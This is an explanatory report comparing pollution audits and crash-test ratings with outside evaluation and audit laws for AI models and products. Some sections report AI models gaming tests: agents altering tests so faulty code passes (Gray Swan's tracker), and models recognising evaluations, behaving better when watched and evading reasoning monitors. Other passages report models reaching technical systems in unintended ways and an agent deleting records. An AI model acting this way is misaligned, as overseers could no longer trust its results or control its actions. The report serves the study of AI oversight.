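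Other states did not follow Gujarat's example. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but in 2019 still relied on factories certifying their own compliance once a year. Nationally, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment and forbids auditors to accept gifts from the companies they audit or hold a financial interest in them. It left fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from payment. The rules also let auditors take on work assigned by the company itself, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment.

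*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, adds that nobody has to publish the audit reports and that an official's findings override an auditor's. The government put the National Productivity Council in charge of the scheme in March 2026. At the end of May, the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### What AI assessment lacks

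Backchecks worked in Gujarat because the auditor and the college measured the same thing. The amount of each pollutant in a litre of waste water can be measured, the law sets a maximum, and a second sample ten days later could show that the first reading was false. "Safe for pupils" has no unit or legal limit, so two honest assessors can disagree about whether a chatbot handled a conversation well, just as the physicians in the Stanford pilot disagreed about a discharge summary.

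Some AI safety claims can be checked by counting failures. Suppose an assessor reports that a chatbot gives harmful replies to 2% of questions about self-harm, and a second tester asks 200 new questions about self-harm and gets 12 harmful replies, or 6%. If the true rate were 2%, a result that bad would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests, so the first report was almost certainly too favourable. Both testers would need to judge replies by the same rules, and the vendor would have to leave the model unchanged between the tests. This method works for common failures, but backchecking a claim of one severe error in 100,000 would take as much reading as the original check.

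Even an accurate figure would have no legal consequence, since there is no general limit on harmful replies. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the state pollution board punished very high readings. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power at about one plant in ten. Vendors that sell to schools rarely face anything similar, so an honest report of poor results would matter only if buyers saw it and went elsewhere.

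Gujarat's plants also had to be audited, and one body licensed all the auditors. A plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not lawfully hire a more lenient one. An AI vendor can usually refuse an assessment, or pay for several and show customers the best. Paying AI auditors from a pooled fund would not change that unless the assessment were also compulsory.

The colleges that did the backchecks had licences for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking. An AI assessor rechecking a rival's work might exaggerate the rival's mistakes, or overlook them in the hope of the same treatment. Universities could do the rechecking instead, but they would need a fee from someone other than the vendor, which NCS4 did not have when it tested Evolv's scanner.

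## Crash-test ratings paid for by insurers and governments

Car insurers in the United States, which pay when a car protects its occupants badly, fund independent crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a non-profit that three insurance associations founded in 1959, and it has published crash ratings since 1995, according to its *Who we are*. Carmakers are not its customers, so a carmaker that dislikes its rating cannot take its business to a more lenient tester. In Europe, governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies back a similar programme called Euro NCAP, although carmakers may pay for its tests.

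### How a crash becomes a rating

IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers. A carmaker that wants an extra, unscheduled test must reimburse IIHS for the car. In the original front test, described in IIHS's *About our tests*, 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Engineers then measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin and read sensors in the dummy's head, neck, chest and legs. They also put greasepaint on the dummy before the crash to see what it hit, because a taller or shorter person could be injured where the dummy had a near miss.

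The engineers turn the test results into one of four ratings (good, acceptable, marginal or poor), so a buyer doesn't need to know the numbers behind it. In the roof-strength test, which IIHS ran until 2022, a roof that withstood at least four times the car's weight was rated good, and one that withstood less than two and a half times was rated poor.

IIHS also gives awards to cars that do well across its tests. In 2018 a car needed good ratings in five tests to qualify for the basic award, FenderBender (2018) reported, so a strong roof could not make up for a weak side. NCS4, by contrast, averaged its scores for Evolv's scanner, so the scanner received a 2.84 despite scoring 1.3 for knives.

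A buyer could easily miss that front ratings can't be used to compare a small car with a heavy one. The force of each test crash depends on the car's own weight, and the heavier of two cars rated good usually protects its occupants better.

Some ratings also rest on the carmaker's own test. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), an established carmaker can crash a car itself and send in video, photographs, cabin measurements and sensor readings. IIHS checks them, assigns the rating and destroys the detailed data. A carmaker with no record at IIHS can submit only the passenger-side front test, and only if the car has already earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. IIHS accepts no company data for its newest front test.

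### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

Car safety ratings have an advantage over almost every seal and certificate for AI, because researchers can compare them with what happened on the road. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund calculated the share of drivers in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 who died. They included only cars with standard side airbags, so that the comparison would not simply measure the effect of airbags. IIHS's published rating also reflects how a dummy in the back seat fares, so they recalculated it for the driver alone.

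| Side rating | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes, by published rating | The same, by driver-only rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 91 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 135 | 136 |
| Marginal | 126 | 190 |
| Poor | 277 | 347 |

After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the study found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS quotes this figure to car buyers, but it comes from the driver-only rating, which buyers do not normally see. By the published rating, the gap is 67% before any adjustment, and the two middle grades are in the wrong order. That reversal is based on 78 deaths and could be chance. Careful people may also choose safer cars. Counting deaths per crash removes differences in how often people crash, but not in how fast they were going.

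The evidence for the front tests is weaker. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but not in every group of vehicles. IIHS now puts the reduction at 46% for a good car against a poor one in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle. For a newer front test, discussed below, the reduction is 12% across all frontal crashes, though the website shows the same "good" rating for each test.

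IIHS staff did most of this research. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?* (2007), two university economists, Harless and Hoffer, instead compared versions of the same model that had received different ratings, since similar people tend to drive them. Ratings from both IIHS and the government's own programme predicted driver deaths in passenger cars, but not in trucks. VCU News' *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that the worst-rated trucks had lower death rates, on average, than the best-rated ones. The economists urged caution about the IIHS results because they had few models to compare. Still, a truck buyer in those years would have been wrong to assume that ratings worked as well for trucks as for cars.

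Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, for about $600 million in contributions from insurers. For each test and year they used the formula

lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) ÷ (1 − *E* × *G*)

where *F* is the number of deaths, *E* is the cut in the death rate that goes with a good rating, *G* is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and *G*₀ is that share when the test began. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating cuts the death rate by 20%, and the share of good cars has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 160 ÷ 0.82, or about 195 lives.

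The estimate of 48,352 lives saved assumes that without the ratings the share of good cars would have stayed at 10%. Carmakers would surely have made some of the improvements anyway, as federal standards tightened and buyers came to expect airbags. Schumacher and colleagues, who all work for IIHS, tried to allow for this by leaving out cars without certain safety features, but they did not adjust for drivers' age or the weight of the car. Government researchers credited almost no lives directly to crash ratings in their own 2024 count, because they had already counted the same improvements under particular technologies and rules. The ratings very likely saved many lives, but the estimate could be well above the true number.

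### The side that IIHS did not test

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the original front test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS added a harder small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. The impact misses the main crumple zone and can push the wheel into the driver's footwell. At first, most vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings. Within four years 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating.

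IIHS crashed only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly worse, within normal variation |
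| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly worse, within normal variation |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially worse |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Pushed in up to 10 inches further; door pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially worse |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Pushed in up to 13 inches further; door opened |

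Six of the seven got a lower rating, but the structure was clearly weaker in only four. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. A buyer could not have spotted the problem by looking, since even with the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides.

IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. They had not cheated, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. But a family reading "good" would hardly have guessed that the rating applied only to the driver's seat.

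IIHS also crashed the passenger sides of the CR-V and the RAV4 in its older 40% overlap test, and both would have earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that testers in countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides for it.

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Some carmakers were slow to react. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and the passenger side was rated poor, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). Five of the seven small SUVs in that round earned good ratings, as most vehicles do now. Since 2024, IIHS has combined both sides into a single rating.

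A crash test becomes less useful as more vehicles do well on it. Only 17% of vehicles earned a good rating in the first year of the side test, but by 2010 every vehicle tested did, so the rating no longer helped buyers choose. Energy Star's dishwasher label had the same problem. IIHS replaced the side test in 2021 with one that involves 82% more energy, and in 2022 it added a second dummy, in the back seat, to the original front test. The IIHS (2026) awards require better protection for back-seat passengers, and 63 vehicles had qualified by March. A public set of test questions for chatbots would also need regular replacement, probably much more often. IIHS took five years to start rating the passenger side, while a vendor may change its chatbot's underlying model several times a year.

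### What carmakers pay for in Europe

Euro NCAP gives cars up to five stars, and there is good evidence that the stars reflect real injury risk. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared how the occupants of each car fared in the same two-car crash. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two or none for severe and fatal injuries, with no clear difference for minor ones. In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues used 202,360 two-car crashes from Swedish police records. The risk of a fatal injury was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22% lower.

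Carmakers have more influence at Euro NCAP than at IIHS. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which sets the rules for 2026, lets either a member organisation or the carmaker sponsor a car and pay for its tests. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, though no make may use the same one more than three times in a row. Gujarat's court set a similar limit on the state's pollution auditors, who misreported anyway. Carmakers also supply technical data and predicted results for parts of the assessment, and Euro NCAP keeps these confidential.

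Several other rules make it hard for a carmaker to use that influence. Euro NCAP selects the cars at random, sometimes at the factory. If inspectors find prototype parts, they repeat the test and apply stricter selection to that company's next two models, choosing the cars at least a month after customers start receiving them. A carmaker also cannot avoid a bad result simply by not applying, because a member can sponsor a model that has no rating six months after the first cars are registered. AI vendors face no comparable rules. Kullgren and colleagues compared cars by their stars, not by who had paid for the tests, so their study does not show whether sponsorship makes ratings more generous.

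Euro NCAP also records and publishes the software version of each car it tests. If a chatbot's certificate listed the version tested, a school could check whether the vendor had changed the product since the test.

### Who bears the loss when AI fails

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a car insurer is the deployer's insurer. A clinic's malpractice insurer may have to pay if an error in an AI-written note harms a patient. Because it covers many clinics, it could notice a pattern that no single clinic would see. It could also spread the cost of testing an AI note-taker across all of them.

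In 2026, however, many insurers are trying to avoid these losses. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Car insurers could not exclude car accidents, so they had to care how cars performed. An insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to find out which AI note-taker is safest, and the clinic using it bears the loss. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market in the United States.

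Other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), but an AI agent that deletes a clinic's records by mistake has not hacked anything. A school or clinic should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers errors by the AI product it plans to buy.

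Some companies sell insurance for AI. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Armilla insures companies that deploy AI and sells performance warranties to vendors. AIUC, which issues the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, comes closest to combining insurance with a crash test, although the agent's seller pays.

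Insurers could in theory charge less to a clinic that chose a well-tested product. Partnership on AI has urged them to adjust premiums, or make cover conditional, based on how a customer manages risk and whether it uses independent assessors. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, calls this the right long-term model and says that Armilla, Wahl's employer, is working towards it. But Wahl concedes that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing, and an insurer cannot offer a fair discount for a test result until it knows how much lower claims are for products with that result.

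Finding that out takes the kind of data that car researchers have. Teoh and Lund had 357 deaths and an estimate of the roughly 267,000 crashes in which they occurred. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that an early study of AI losses covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, and that deployers barely appear in it. Schools and clinics may have suffered little harm so far. But a family that never learns why a drug allergy was missing from a note will not sue, so the insurer will not see a claim and will have no reason to pay for a test.

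## Outside evaluation and audit laws for AI model developers

A vendor's safety claim often rests on tests that the model developer ran on its own model, because no group pays to test school chatbots or clinical note-takers the way car insurers pay for IIHS's tests of cars. A vendor that builds a tutoring chatbot on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can point schools to the developer's published safety documents. The large developers have recently begun letting outsiders check their work, and in 2026 three American states passed laws on AI audits. Most of this checking covers the models and the developers' internal research, and little of it covers the product a school buys.

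### What a system card covers

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. A typical card reports how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists users who try to trick it, and whether it deceives people in simulated work. It also reports whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Developers invite outside groups to run some of the tests, but they choose the groups and write the card themselves.

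The large developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and lists the safeguards the company promises to have ready when a model reaches them. The system card for a new model then reports whether the model has crossed a threshold. Because the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, the framework and system card are still largely self-attestation, though far more detailed than a brochure.

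Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks. A school is more likely to worry about a chatbot that mishandles a pupil's remark about self-harm or marks a correct answer wrong. Some model cards include tests on self-harm, but these rarely match the wording, age group or conversation length that a school would see.

### Why the product may behave differently

A vendor that builds a product on an AI model changes how the model behaves. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. It also connects the model to its own documents, adds filters, and may choose a smaller and cheaper model than the developer's best. Even instructions that look harmless can make the product less safe. For example, a chatbot told to be encouraging and keep pupils engaged may encourage a pupil whose plan is dangerous. Other additions can make the product safer, such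 as a filter that sends every mention of self-harm to a teacher. Only tests of the finished product can show whether it is safer or less safe than the developer's model card suggests.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with professional AI testers, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. She says that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game". The article also notes that one model can be used for customer service, clinical recommendations and insurance decisions, and that each use can fail differently.

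A model developer's card may cover only a small part of a product. In a clinical note-taker, for example, a patient's allergy reaches the record only if the speech software transcribes it, the model keeps it, and the vendor's template puts it in the right field. The card could at best describe the second step. If each step works 99% of the time, about 3 allergies in 100 will not be recorded correctly.

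In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system by testing one part of it. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks", because companies adjust the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. A vendor that quotes a system card should be able to name the model version it runs and say whether the card covers that version.

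### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better in a test than in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing findings that weaken its own evidence, which vendors almost never do in advertisements.

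A model's ability to recognise tests could make it look much safer than it is. In a hypothetical example, a model gives a harmful reply to 5% of worrying questions in ordinary use but to only 0.5% when it suspects a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 1.4% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%), less than a third of the true rate. A model that notices a test does not always behave better, but when it does, the developer could publish the lower figure in good faith. eClinicalWorks allegedly typed the test's drug codes into its software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

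### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

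Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the private evidence and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books. Anthropic also said that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

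METR published two reports on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The first report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that, on tasks with a clear specification, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One measure, based on an index combining many tests, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered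 the estimate to 1.4. Pieces advertised its error rate as a single number, but a vendor could give buyers a similar range.

The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined part of a report Anthropic had published in August on the dangers of its models. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

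Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but an outsider testing the finished model could not have learned how close to a doubling the company thought it was.

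### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its terms, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

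Press reports in October had each correctly described part of this arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence readers would see.

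Redaction matters more when the missing evidence is ambiguous, because readers cannot choose between interpretations of evidence they have not seen. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report with five redactions and judged that publishing the missing passages would have hurt the company somewhat without helping the public much. In November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

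METR stated at the top of the page that Anthropic had removed evidence, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. NCS4's white paper on Evolv's scanner did not indicate that a fuller private version existed. A school that knows evidence is missing can ask for it, or at least trust the summary less.

Developers have reason to be careful with their secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

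### How independent METR is

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It would therefore not lose a fee by issuing an unfavourable report, whereas an accountant who issues SOC 2 reports could. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models without charge. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

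In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence standards that apply to accountants, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

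The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR could therefore lose valuable access by being too harsh, even though it would lose no money. In Gujarat, the researchers took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the plants, while Anthropic's arrangement addresses only the payment.

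Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two reports appeared. The reports are some evidence against the strongest form of the criticism, since METR disputed Anthropic's judgment about the warning threshold and objected to its public wording. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, so some of its work does not depend on anyone's permission. But on the largest question, whether the risk was low, METR agreed with Anthropic, its host. That single agreement doesn't show whether METR would have disagreed if the risk had not been low.

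For a school, the subject of the reports is a bigger limitation than METR's friendships. METR studied whether AI could speed up AI research or escape human control, and did not test how Claude replies to a 13-year-old.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish.

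| Layer | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use |
| 2 | A separate team inside the company | Check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from the other three and see that the company acts on them |

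In the first two layers, companies assess themselves. Only the third brings in an outsider, whose report goes to the company's own board. Companies also promised to stop their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done this during testing.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

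Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, pointed out in November that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give a team like METR's free access to its offices for months. Another might pay a firm that helped design its controls to review a narrow part of them, and both could announce that an independent evaluator had checked their safeguards. Evolv's claim to have a "fully independent third party" behind its scanner shows how loosely a seller can use an undefined term.

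The government's reviews are even harder to use. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished it on schedule by 1 August but would not say whether they would publish it. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Buyers need to know at least which models the reviewers examined and which abilities they tested, though there may be good reasons to keep some test details secret, as the 16 drug codes show.

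### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

Some outside testing does not need a developer's permission. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with results from its own safety tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, for example by altering a test so that their faulty software passes instead of fixing the software. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios, and the results varied widely.

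| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Flash model, part of its faster and cheaper line, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A vendor that says its product is "powered by Google's Gemini" could be using either model, and could switch between them to save money. The developer's name is a poor guide, so a school should ask which exact model the vendor uses.

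The results cover only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% requires at least about 120 runs, so Gray Swan must have repeated its scenarios several times, but repetition doesn't test new kinds of situation. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to result from the choice of scenarios, but the order of the top two models could change with different ones. An agent that rarely cheats at office work may also still give a pupil bad advice.

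Gray Swan has commercial interests in the industry it ranks. It sells security testing and protective software for AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported its tests in their system cards. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first in the tracker. IIHS, by contrast, sells nothing to the carmakers it rates. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the tracker did publish bad scores for two large companies. Another laboratory could settle the doubt by repeating some of the scenarios, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

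The wider field has the same problem. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. Fathom notes that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, and that the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is currently "nearly impossible" and that, without clear standards, evaluators work out with the client what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". Buyers should keep the Evolv criteria in mind here. The client may know the product best, but the evaluation report should state which criteria came from the client.

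### A proposal for auditing the developers

Brundage and colleagues proposed a fuller system in January 2026. The 48 contributors come from universities, think tanks and organisations that test or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, so some would gain work from it. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

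The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour such as giving false medical information, theft of data or models, and wider social harms such as encouraging self-harm. This scope is closer to what a clinic or school fears than METR's work at Anthropic is. The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
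|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a minimum for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word, and look at risks across the company | Proposed as the next goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
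| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Judged by the AAL scale, no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by an AI developer. Even a good AAL-1 report mainly shows that the systems looked sound on the evidence the company supplied. Buyers would learn much more from a label that gave the audit's level than from one that said only "independently audited", provided they knew what the levels meant.

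To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent study of arrangements that make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit, but does not commit to one. Gujarat's experience suggests starting with a fixed fee and having someone other than the company assign the auditor.

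Two of the recommendations resemble backchecks. Under one, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund studies of audit quality and publish the results. Under the other, policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the federal board that inspects public companies' auditors, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Peer review of SOC 2 firms has no real equivalent of either.

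Companies could correct factual errors through a structured process but could not influence the conclusions. In the Evolv case, NCS4 and the company went through 14 drafts with no such limit on the company's influence. The public would see summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A certificate that expired when the vendor changed its model would solve one of the school's most awkward problems, but the proposal covers only frontier developers, so it would exclude a small vendor running an older model on its own computers.

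The paper also recommends that public buyers require frontier audits, especially in health and defence. That could help small deployers most, because a national health service might be able to make OpenAI submit to an audit, which a four-doctor clinic cannot do.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, is warier of outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists ways a badly designed system could fail. Assessors could overlook the most important causes of risk or ignore the harms that affect people most, and the system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company could use a clean report to answer complaints about problems the auditor never examined.

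The same article describes eight factors that an effective scheme would require. Its companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), explains that even honest assessors find it hard to build a test that measures what they want to know, to predict how people will use a system, and to agree on which risks matter most. These difficulties are reasons to keep a certificate's claims narrow. "Gave no harmful reply to 2,000 questions about self-harm from pupils aged 11 to 16, using the version of 3 November" would be more useful to a school than "safe for education".

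### New audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the 2026 state laws. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it presents them as progress.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which will require frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The act also sets rules for auditor access, record keeping and publication of the results. Developers will have to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. However, the act focuses on catastrophic risks and applies to model developers, not to vendors that sell chatbots to schools.

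California passed two laws on AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's name for private bodies that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Once the registry is running, a clinic will be able to look up the firm named on a vendor's certificate. But unlike a SOC 2 firm's peer review, registration alone is not evidence of the quality of the firm's work.

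Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law. The legislature could consider a bill in early 2027.

| Law | What it requires | Who checks | What a small deployer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of frontier developers | Outside auditor | Published results on catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Standards for verification organisations | Working groups write them first | Nothing yet |
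| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | The state keeps the list | A way to look up an auditor |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of licensing | Legislative commission | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act, most education uses | Proof that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | The company that provides the system | The company's signed declaration |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools | Outside auditor | Published summaries, if employers post them |

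The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company that turned out to be a fraud. Losing its reputation ruined Andersen, but only after investors had lost their money. None of the three states appears to have set up anything like the federal body that inspects company auditors.

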